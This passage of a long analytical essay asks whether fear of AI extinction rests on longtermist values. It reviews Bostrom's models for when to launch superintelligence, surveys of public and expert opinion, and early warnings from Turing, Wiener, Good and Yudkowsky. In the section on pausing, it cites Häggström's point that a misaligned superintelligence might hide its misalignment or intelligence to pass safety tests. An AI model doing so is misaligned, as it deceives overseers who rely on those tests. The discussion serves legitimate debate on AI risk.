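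Risk aversion pushes the date back. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though the gamble wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom takes his main estimate of risk aversion from health economics. Including it lengthens all but one of the delays in the table, by about four months to more than four years.

### Pausing at the last stage

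Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time needed to build AGI from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers can study the system itself and use its abilities. Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems. A pause is therefore most valuable in that early period, and in the model the best pause often lasts a few months or a few years.

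The same reasoning can favour getting to AGI sooner. In some cases where AGI would take five years by default, the best choice is to speed up and launch years early. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then possibly slow down before full deployment.

He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The starting risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

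This is sensible as long as the tests measure what they should. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its misalignment, or even how intelligent it is. If so, the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects might be partly illusory, and passing a test would be much weaker evidence of safety.

### Jones's dilemma

Jones studied a related trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), before his work on safety spending. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. How long the planner runs it depends greatly on how quickly the benefits of extra wealth diminish. When AI also lowers death rates, the planner tolerates much more risk in total.

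A simplified example shows why. By Jones's later figures, an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, or roughly 4.5 years of consumption for each of the 40 years left. Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the value of a year rises from 4.5 to 6.8, and people should accept any risk below 34%. If the benefit of extra money fades faster, so that even unlimited wealth could add only 1 to the value of a year, the value rises only to 5.4, and people should accept only risks below 17%.

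If AI also doubles everyone's remaining life, the two limits rise to 67% and 58%. Someone who already has plenty to spend gains little from more money but a great deal from more years to spend it in. Selfish support for a risky launch therefore depends mainly on the hope of a longer life, as in Bostrom's model.

### Problems with the death rate and the medicine

A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, it implies about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. Most people die in old age, so fewer people would die during a short pause than his model implies.

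The error makes a large difference in the simplest timing model. With today's actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about a decade instead of eight months. If life after the launch is twice as good and we discount at 3%, the best wait is about two years, instead of an immediate launch as in Bostrom's table. The correction is smaller in this case because delay also postpones the better life. Bostrom's richer models have the same problem, since they also start from a death rate of 1 in 40.

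The medical gains are also uncertain. All the delays in the table assume that a successful launch gives people an average of 1,400 more years of life. If it gives them only 60, the best delay in the simplest model is almost 11 years when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom calls his 1,400-year figure conservative because it ignores possibilities like uploading minds to computers. But new treatments need trials, factories and clinics, as he points out himself when he doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths quickly.

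Bostrom's models also show that an anti-ageing breakthrough without AGI can make much longer waits worthwhile. If we expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would harm living people less than a ten-year wait does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, or ask how much sooner it might come if governments paid for it. Ordinary medical research carries almost no risk of extinction, so it is an important alternative to an early launch.

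Another weakness is that these models treat failure as a quick death. A small group that controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Some people would consider that worse than death, and they should wait longer than the models recommend. Discounting and risk aversion don't fix this, because every model assigns zero value to the years after a failed launch.

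### Who gains and who consents

Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, makes the best launch date even earlier. The exception is the view that people who reach about seventy have already had a full life. This view favours waiting, because an early launch mainly endangers the young, but Bostrom rejects it.

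His argument assumes that poor people would receive the medicine. If only one person in ten did, the average remaining life would still rise to 176 years, so by that measure the launch would be justified at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit. Bostrom mentions that the leading country and the developers might gain more than others, but he leaves the issue outside the scope of his paper, and none of his richer models includes it.

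Häggström's main concern is consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He considers it a particularly dangerous kind of paternalism to reply that they misunderstand their own interests.

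A defender of early launch could say that people dying of cancer never consented to a pause either, but most people distinguish between killing people and failing to rescue them. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Launching at a risk of 18.6% could then mean the certain death of about 1.5 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. Almost nobody would approve of that, even though the average lifespan would rise greatly. This objection applies to every refined version of the model, and it doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

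An old man might also accept a later launch for the sake of his young granddaughter. Bostrom replies that she may want an earlier one for his sake, so the two wishes roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but not for a couple who hope to have grandchildren one day, because grandchildren who don't exist yet have no wishes that could cancel the couple's. Häggström adds that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's framework doesn't account for this.

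Häggström also objects to the decision to publish. He calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while policymakers act on it. Bostrom does state the restriction plainly, and philosophers often study one moral view at a time. But Häggström's worry about how people will use the paper is fair, because the surgery comparison is much easier to remember than the qualifications.

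Other reactions don't fit the idea that longtermists want caution and their critics don't. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), whose writer favours acceleration, the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos praised the paper, while Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics, called it abhorrent. The argument Torres condemned gives no weight to future generations.

### Adding future people to the model

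Adding one term to Bostrom's simplest timing model shows how much the omission matters. The term gives humanity's survival beyond the present generation some fixed value, which is lost if the launch kills everyone. We also assume that nothing else threatens humanity during the wait.

If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months when only living people count. It rises to about seven years if humanity's later survival matters as much as the 1,400-year lives of everyone now alive, and to about 28 years if it matters ten times as much. Giving it equal weight is like caring about one more generation of the same size and lifespan, so a decision-maker can reach a very different answer from Bostrom's without coming close to strong longtermism.

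If the starting risk is only 1%, however, even someone who gives the future ten times the weight of the present should launch at once. With a hundred times the weight, the best delay is about 18 years.

### Longtermists who would accept replacement

This calculation assumes that the future loses its value if people die out. That would be true if an asteroid sterilised the Earth. But if an AI killed us and then built a flourishing civilisation of its own, a strictly impartial utilitarian might think that most of the future's value had survived.

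It follows that longtermism alone doesn't imply much concern about human extinction from AI. Killing everyone alive would still be terrible, but mainly for the people killed. If only their interests are at stake, they may have reason to want superintelligence sooner. If a ten-year pause halved a 2% risk of extinction, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, but about 620 million people would die during the pause. If AI medicine would have saved most of them, the pause would be worse for people alive today than no pause.

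One reply is that AI successors might not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them would be worth no more than an empty one. Many philosophers and effective altruists think that machines could be conscious, but nobody knows how to tell whether one is.

Conscious AIs might also use the universe badly. Our descendants would inherit much of our culture and psychology, so they would probably value much of what we value. An AI that had escaped its designers' control might pursue something we would find worthless. The counterargument is that AIs trained on human writing may resemble us more than this suggests, and that our values are not an impartial standard.

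Uncertainty about whether AI successors would have moral value gives longtermists some reason to delay. If there is a 50% chance that they would have none, replacing humanity carries a 50% chance of losing the value of an enormous future. But an impartial utilitarian must also count the possibility that the successors would live better lives than we do, which weakens this argument. A better argument is that delay keeps both options open, because people could still create AI successors later, once they understand consciousness better, whereas extinction is irreversible.

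Others simply prefer that humanity continue. They feel an obligation to the generations before and after them, or a loyalty to humans that they don't claim is impartial. This is an understandable reason to fear AI, and probably a common one. But it isn't part of longtermism, the view that we should care about the long-term future, which doesn't specify who should live in it. This is why Hendrycks's fear about utilitarians at AI companies makes sense.

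### Which delays need future people

If only living people count, the size of the risk limits how long a delay can be worthwhile, because a pause can't save more people than the AI would have killed. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch, an assumption very favourable to AI, the longest acceptable delay is the time it takes for ordinary deaths to equal the expected deaths from AI.

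| Risk that AI kills everyone | Longest delay worth accepting, even if it removes the whole risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47 days |
| 1% | 15 months |
| 5% | 6 years |
| 10% | 13 years |

Deaths will rise as the population ages, so the longer periods are slightly too long. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of these deaths, the shorter delays could be about ten times as long. Someone who expects no medical gains at all could defend an even longer ban for the sake of people alive today, because they would lose only money and convenience.

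On almost any of these assumptions, living people have reason to support a pause of a few months when testing is most useful, if the risk is at least 1% and the pause removes a good part of it. Spending on safety research is even easier to defend because it needn't delay anything.

More than half of the people alive today would die before a fifty-year ban on superintelligence ended. If superintelligence could have given them much longer lives, removing a 1% or even a 10% risk of extinction wouldn't make up for that loss. To justify such a ban at those levels of risk, its supporters need to value future generations or appeal to something else, such as the right not to have others gamble with our lives.

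Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban of unlimited duration, and they don't need to appeal to future generations to justify it, because they think disaster is almost certain. This forecast separates them from Bostrom's typical reader. At a 99% risk with no safety progress, never launching is the best choice even in Bostrom's simplest timing model, which leaves out future generations.

Practical problems can count against a pause on either moral view. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret military programmes or less careful countries, and that computing power might build up during a pause and make progress explosive once it resumed. He thinks a leading company that uses up its head start by pausing is less likely to cause such problems than a government ban, although current leads amount to only a few months. An international agreement could last much longer, but it might require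 oppressive enforcement or become permanent. A permanent ban should worry many longtermists as much as anyone, since a humanity that never built superintelligence might lose most of the future they hope to protect.

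## Surveys and experiments on why people fear extinction

Even if the danger to people alive today is a good reason to fear extinction, people may fear it for some other reason. If the critics are right that longtermist values motivate worry about AI extinction, people who worry about it should hold those values more often than other people do, and strengthening the values should strengthen the worry. Psychologists and pollsters have studied both the values and the worry, but rarely in the same people.

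### Comparing two disasters

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference in badness is greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

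The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone who mainly minds the deaths should choose it. Someone who mainly minds the loss of humanity's future should choose the second, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild. Schubert and his co-authors say that people who choose the second find extinction "uniquely bad".

"The Psychology of Existential Risk" reports an experiment in which 1,251 British participants each saw one of five versions of a question based on Derek Parfit's thought experiment. In the plain version, 83% ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills most people as worse, and extinction as worst. They were then asked which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Only 23% of them (50 of 213) chose the second difference, which the paper counts as finding extinction uniquely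 bad. Parfit also thought the second difference was greater, but he had predicted that most people would disagree.

The other versions were meant to help explain this result. One replaced people with zebras. Another replaced death with sterility, so that 80% or 100% of people could no longer have children. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. The last described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

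| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | Plain | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

The reminder doubled the share in both countries. Schubert and colleagues infer that people often fail to think about the long term, and might agree that extinction is uniquely bad if they reflected more. In support, they found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold this view. But the reminder also told people in bold type what to consider, and some may have taken this as a sign of which answer was expected. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and about three-fifths of the Americans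 chose the first difference.

The sterility version is especially informative because nobody dies in it. The world loses the generations who would have followed, and people who wanted children lose that hope. Fewer than half of the British participants and 29% of the Americans found universal sterility uniquely bad, and the American figure wasn't significantly higher than in the plain version. If most people dreaded extinction mainly because it would end the human future, these percentages should have been much larger.

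The test sets a high bar. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so a participant who chooses the second has to think that ending humanity is worse than a further 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it as bad as 4 billion further deaths would choose the first, despite caring a great deal about the future. The 23% are therefore closer to strong longtermists than to ordinary ones. They may also include people who, like the historian in the earlier example, mourn the loss of every language and science. This may be especially true in the utopian version, which mentions that human knowledge and culture would be lost forever.

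The last row of the table is the best experimental evidence for the critics. Of the 28 people devoted to reducing existential risk who answered the main question in the plain version, which did not mention the future, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason people devote themselves to the cause.

But the researchers recruited these people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many had probably already seen Parfit's thought experiment. They also kept only those who ranked existential risk above every other cause, which would have excluded anyone who fears AI but thinks malaria matters more. They didn't ask about AI separately from other risks. So the study shows that longtermist values are common among effective altruists who put existential risk first, but it doesn't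 show that such values explain fear of AI.

### Whether higher stakes change people's priorities

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. About two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad, and under a tenth said it would be good. In an earlier study by Schubert and colleagues, which offered no neutral option, 78% of Americans thought extinction would be bad.

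The American participants also rated possible reasons why extinction would be bad. They rated as strongest the loss of all human progress, the breach of our duty to protect future generations, and the suffering of the people who would die. The first two reasons go beyond the interests of people alive today, so many ordinary people have longtermist reasons for thinking extinction bad, on the broad definition of longtermism.

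This fits with the earlier experiment, because people can accept that a duty to future generations is a strong reason without thinking it outweighs billions of deaths. It is less clear that this reason motivates them, because participants rated a list the researchers had written and may not have thought of some of the reasons before.

The wording of a question can also make the public look much more or much less concerned. In one of the American studies, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In another, participants ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Coleman and colleagues obtained both results from similar samples.

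They also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median American answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual risk was 5%. In China the figures were 40% and 15%. A 30% chance of extinction means 2.4 billion expected deaths among people alive today. A strong longtermist would set a far lower threshold, so very few of these participants can have reasoned like Bostrom.

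Two experiments tested whether people would give extinction more priority if they thought harder about the stakes. In the first, 1,000 participants said how likely human extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's top priority. About 500 of them had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This group gave a median of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% for the others. But when participants had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, the two groups gave almost identical answers.

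In the second experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. They practised on examples, including a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, and the researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction. The training made no difference to the priority they gave extinction. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%, compared with 12% among people who hadn't taken the training.

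This counts against the idea that an inclination to calculate expected value is enough to make ordinary people prioritize preventing extinction. The study is a weaker test of longtermism, because the training taught a method of calculation without arguing that future lives matter. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If so, the reasons people give for their priorities may not be what produced them, and this is as true of committed longtermists as of anyone else.

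### Concern for future generations

*Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire that measures longtermism using items drawn from the writings of longtermist philosophers. Researchers often use it to divide participants into longtermists and everyone else. Participants count as longtermists if their concern for future generations is above average and does not decline much for people in the distant future. Because the average depends on who takes part, this test is better for comparing people than for counting how many longtermists there are.

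Earlier studies found that people who qualify give more than others to charities that benefit future generations. They also have more moral concern for animals, rainforests, and foreigners and other outgroups alive today. They see climate change as a greater threat and take more action against it.

These findings make the critics' claim harder to test. If a poll found that longtermists worry more about AI, the cause might be their concern for people in the distant future, or it might be that they worry more about strangers in general, including the eight billion now alive. To separate these explanations, researchers would also have to measure concern for living strangers and check whether longtermists still worried more about AI than equally compassionate people who aren't longtermists.

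A milder concern for future generations is widespread. *Responsibility to future generations* draws on surveys from 34 countries and finds that people care about the welfare of future generations even when this means giving up present benefits. Their politics, age and gender make almost no difference. But the level of support depends on how the question is asked. In older European surveys of nearly 42,000 people, the share citing future generations as a reason to protect the environment ranged from 25% to 79%. In one set of surveys, interviewers recorded whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while in the other they offered a checklist.

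Someone can want to leave their grandchildren a decent climate and still think that 80% of humanity dying would be nearly as bad as extinction. A critic who counts everyone with this milder concern for future generations as a longtermist will find that longtermists are common both among people who fear AI and among people who don't.

### Who expects a catastrophe from AI

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked how likely AI was to cause either extinction or permanent disempowerment, which such surveys often combine. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents answered 5% or more. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the project's lead researcher, lists rounds of the survey in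 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Alexander cites the 2024 round, in which over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least 10%. If the two samples are comparable, the typical estimate roughly doubled in about a year.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey. He objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" for granted. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. If many of the others didn't take part because they thought the questions were silly, the survey overstates how worried the field is. The overstatement would be smaller if most of them were just busy.

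AI Impacts invited researchers based on their publications, not their membership in any movement, so its result is awkward for the critics. If half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, then either longtermism is much more common among machine-learning researchers than anyone has shown, or many people who aren't longtermists think there is a serious risk. The second explanation seems much more likely. But AI Impacts asked for a forecast, and someone can put the probability at 10% without worrying about it.

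The same applies to American national security professionals, who have even fewer obvious ties to longtermism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of this group, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or exceeded what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. However, a catastrophe needn't be extinction, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, supported the survey.

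*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public, mostly American and some British. Participants rated AI as less likely to cause an existential disaster than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Reading five headlines about existential risk raised their belief that AI could cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

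The experiments mainly tested the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, and the headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about those harms. One experiment suggested that the headlines made people see the harms as less significant, by 0.42 points out of ten, but a larger one with 4,800 participants found no such effect. These results are good evidence about individual readers but weaker evidence about parliaments and funders, whose time and money are more limited than a reader's capacity to worry.

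None of these surveys measured both longtermist belief and fear of extinction from AI in the same members of the public. Syropoulos and colleagues asked about climate change, Hoes and Gilardi didn't report on moral views, and Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause.

About three-quarters of Coleman's American participants put the chance of extinction this century at 1% or more, while only 19% of Schubert's American participants found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version. If the two samples were alike, more than half of Americans would put the chance at 1% or more without finding extinction uniquely bad, even if everyone in the 19% also belonged to the three-quarters. This rough estimate comes from paid online panels and covers all causes of extinction, but it makes it hard to argue that only people with strongly longtermist values think extinction could happen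 soon.

### Effective altruists and alignment researchers

Surveys of effective altruists record both moral views and attitudes to AI. AE Studio (2024), a company that does its own alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), surveyed about 250 effective altruists who were working on some cause and about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited them mainly through posts on two online forums and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response.

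About a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. Yet most of the group rated AI risk as at least a somewhat promising cause, so many thought AI worth working on without wanting longtermist causes to come first. Rating a cause "promising" is a weak endorsement, though, and respondents could give that rating to every cause on the list.

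The effective altruists also guessed what the others would say, and they overestimated support for longtermism. They expected over 40% to want longtermist causes as the primary focus, and their peers to be more enthusiastic about AI risk than they were. If active members overestimate how longtermist the movement is, outsiders and former members may well do so too, which is a reason for caution about testimony like Torres's on what members believe.

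In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher from Rethink Priorities, which runs the much larger EA Survey, disputed AE Studio's conclusion that effective altruists are lukewarm about longtermism. In the EA Survey, more respondents agreed than disagreed that the effect of our actions on the very distant future matters most when we try to do good, though the answers formed a cluster on each side. Among the more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations, AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities. On this account, the movement is divided over longtermism, and its most involved members are the most longtermist.

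The two surveys had different questions and different respondents, so both could be accurate. But the EA Survey gives better evidence about priorities, because its sample is larger and it includes a question about how people would allocate resources.

It also supports the critics' claim about this group. According to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, respondents to the 2024 survey who endorsed longtermism gave AI risk higher priority. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers the 2022 survey and its 2023 supplement, reports that AI risk and global poverty were the highest-rated causes. Agreement with the longtermist statement correlated at about 0.46 with favouring longtermist causes over ones that help people sooner. This is a strong relationship for a single survey question, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in priorities.

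The correlation doesn't show that longtermism came first. Someone might join a local group because they care about malaria, become convinced that AI is dangerous, and then find longtermism attractive because it explains why the danger matters so much. People's level of involvement in the movement predicted their priorities better than any belief did. Highly involved people hear more arguments for longtermism and more arguments that AI is dangerous, and the arguments about AI alone could change their minds about it. The Rethink Priorities researcher adds that people who favour the causes labelled "longtermist" may simply differ from others in what evidence they accept. Consistent with this, respondents who thought people should defer to mainstream experts gave AI risk lower priority.

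These figures also describe how people set priorities within a budget. They fit the earlier finding that an appeal to future generations matters more for ranking AI above malaria than for thinking AI dangerous. An effective altruist who believes AI might kill everyone, but would still give the next million dollars to malaria nets, gets a lower AI score in the correlation even if they are as afraid of AI as someone who would give the money to AI safety.

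AE Studio didn't report asking the alignment researchers, whose motives the critics most often describe, about longtermism. These researchers valued compassion highly, but less than the effective altruists did, and they valued individual liberty more. About two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. When AE Studio trained a statistical model to predict that support from people's personalities and moral outlooks, the best single predictor was how much they valued liberty.

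More than 70% of the two groups combined were also very patient when choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later, which AE Studio considers fitting for longtermists. But being willing to wait for one's own money is very different from caring about people who will live in a thousand years.

### Where arguments about AI diverge

Another approach is to examine how people argue about AI outside questionnaires. *Why They Disagree* uses transcripts of the Lex Fridman interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Several language models split each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, then labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and found no invented content.

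The models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each pairing an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one, and judged that 82% of the pairs reached contradictory conclusions. They then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the others were settled. Of these, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and 11% about value judgements. Value judgements would have made up 17% if they had been root disagreements in proportion to how often they appear in the arguments.

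The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop and whether it can be controlled. LeCun thinks superintelligence will emerge gradually and that good AI systems will help contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control over a system that keeps modifying itself, and that an existential disaster would leave no second chance. New evidence about the technology could bring their views closer together.

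The method can detect disagreements over values. In the debate about AI companions, value judgements made up about a third of the disagreements, because guests differed over whether a relationship with a machine could count as real human connection. That debate included few arguments, so the exact share is uncertain. A separate project that spent months bringing opposing experts together also concluded that they disagree about AI risk more over causal claims and forecasts than over morality.

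This is strong evidence against the idea that pessimists fear AI because they hold unusual values that optimists reject. It is weaker evidence about whether their fear depends on longtermism, because a premise both sides share wouldn't show up as a disagreement. The models would show LeCun and Yampolskiy agreeing about values whether both cared mainly about the far future or both cared only about people alive today.

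Podcast guests may also give the reasons they think listeners will accept. They left value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise, and the models had to infer 43% of these judgements from the rest of the argument. Two guests who both assume that extinction would be terrible don't have to explain who they think it would be terrible for.

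## Founding texts and the debate over how to present the risk, 1950 to 2022

The people who first warned about machine intelligence did so in essays and books, where their premises are easier to identify than they would be in a podcast. Several of them appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Their concern would depend on longtermism only if they needed that appeal to show that AI is dangerous at all, rather than to show that the danger outranks other problems.

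### Warnings before longtermism

Alan Turing was writing about thinking machines almost seventy years before effective altruists adopted the word "longtermism" in about 2017. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he listed the fear of them as one of nine objections and made fun of it, arguing that people who found the idea dreadful were merely hoping it was false. He took the fear more seriously in 1951. In a lecture that year, he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk, he called the danger remote but thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He was troubled that human beings might lose their place to something cleverer, and he didn't mention future generations.

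Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described what researchers now call the alignment problem in a 1960 *Science* article. He warned that a machine acting faster than we can follow may do damage before we can stop it, so we should make sure its purpose is the one we really want. He compared such a machine to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a couple's wish for £200 by having their son killed at work. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight wars as a game and wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival, a danger to people already alive when the war starts.

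The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention we ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. In an autobiographical note of 1998, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

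Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person might do almost unlimited damage. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

Joy is an awkward case for both sides. His worry began in 1998, when he talked with Ray Kurzweil, a leading singularitarian, and he took many of his forecasts from Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. But he rejected their hopes, doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be human, and turned to the Dalai Lama for moral guidance. He was concerned about the end of the species as well as the deaths, so he might count as a longtermist under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one, because his argument doesn't depend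 on how many people could live in the future.

### Yudkowsky and the mailing lists

In the 1990s much of the discussion moved to the internet. The Extropians ran a mailing list where Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others argued about nanotechnology, life extension and superintelligence. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His 2002 paper on existential risks appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The critics are right that transhumanists did a great deal to shape the field of existential risk, however much or little eugenics influenced transhumanism.

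But at first these ideas made Yudkowsky impatient for superintelligence. In an essay he first posted in 1996, at seventeen, he wrote that he had had enough of disease, old age and a planetary death rate of 150,000 a day. He expected a superintelligence to work out what was right and then do it, and wrote that if he had to choose between humans and superintelligences, he would side with the latter. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute to help bring about superintelligence.

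Over the next few years he decided that he had been badly wrong. A mind can be extremely good at achieving its goals without having good goals, so designers would have to build good values in, and he came to think this was very hard. In a 2008 book chapter he explained that an AI wouldn't have to hate us to kill us, because we are made of atoms that it could use for something else. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began working on how to make superintelligence safe.

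Yudkowsky changed his mind because he came to expect something different from a superintelligence. He cares about the long-term future too, and wrote a series of posts about what would make one worth living in. But that can't explain the change, since he was at least as excited about the future when he wanted to hurry towards it.

### The astronomical waste argument

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the text most often cited as longtermism's founding calculation. Bostrom starts from the energy that stars radiate into empty space. A civilisation that captured it could support an immense number of people, either as biological humans or as minds running on computers. He assumes that computers powered by one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. He limits the calculation to the Virgo Supercluster,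 the group of galaxies that includes our own.

| | Minds on computers | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| People each star could support at once | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| People alive at once | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Lives lost for each second of delay | Roughly 10<sup>29</sup> | More than 10<sup>13</sup> |

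The last row is based on a life of about a century, or some three billion seconds. On these figures, anyone who brought the settlement of space forward by one second would do more good than any charity ever has. Bostrom argues that safety still matters far more than speed, though he admits that the figures sound like an argument for building technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes a tiny part of the future, while an existential catastrophe wastes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. He concludes that a utilitarian should make reducing existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four".

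In his title, Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, which he ends up ranking second. Later writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss of the whole future, according to *Astronomical waste*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference entry.

The argument doesn't require utilitarianism. Bostrom points out that someone could value friendship, art or noble character instead of pleasure and still reach the same conclusion. That person would only have to think that the value of good lives adds up, and that a life counts for as much in a million years as it does now (Bostrom thinks some discounting would make no difference). Critics attack these assumptions, and this argument's conclusion does depend on them.

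But the paper doesn't argue that AI is dangerous. It treats advanced machine intelligence mainly as a possible benefit, because a technological "singularity" might arrive soon enough to help people already alive. For the dangers, Bostrom refers readers to his paper from the year before, in which he imagines someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The superintelligence turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Readers can see what went wrong without holding any view about the distant future.

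At the end of *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. With six billion people alive, each with about 40 years left, sudden extinction would destroy 240 billion years of life. He puts this loss in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing extinction a very important concern but not a completely dominating one. However, he gives at least a 1% chance that some people alive then could survive to enjoy the settlement of space. That would give them far more to lose from extinction, and also a reason to hurry before they died of old age. His 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence develops this argument.

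### What Bostrom wrote in 2013

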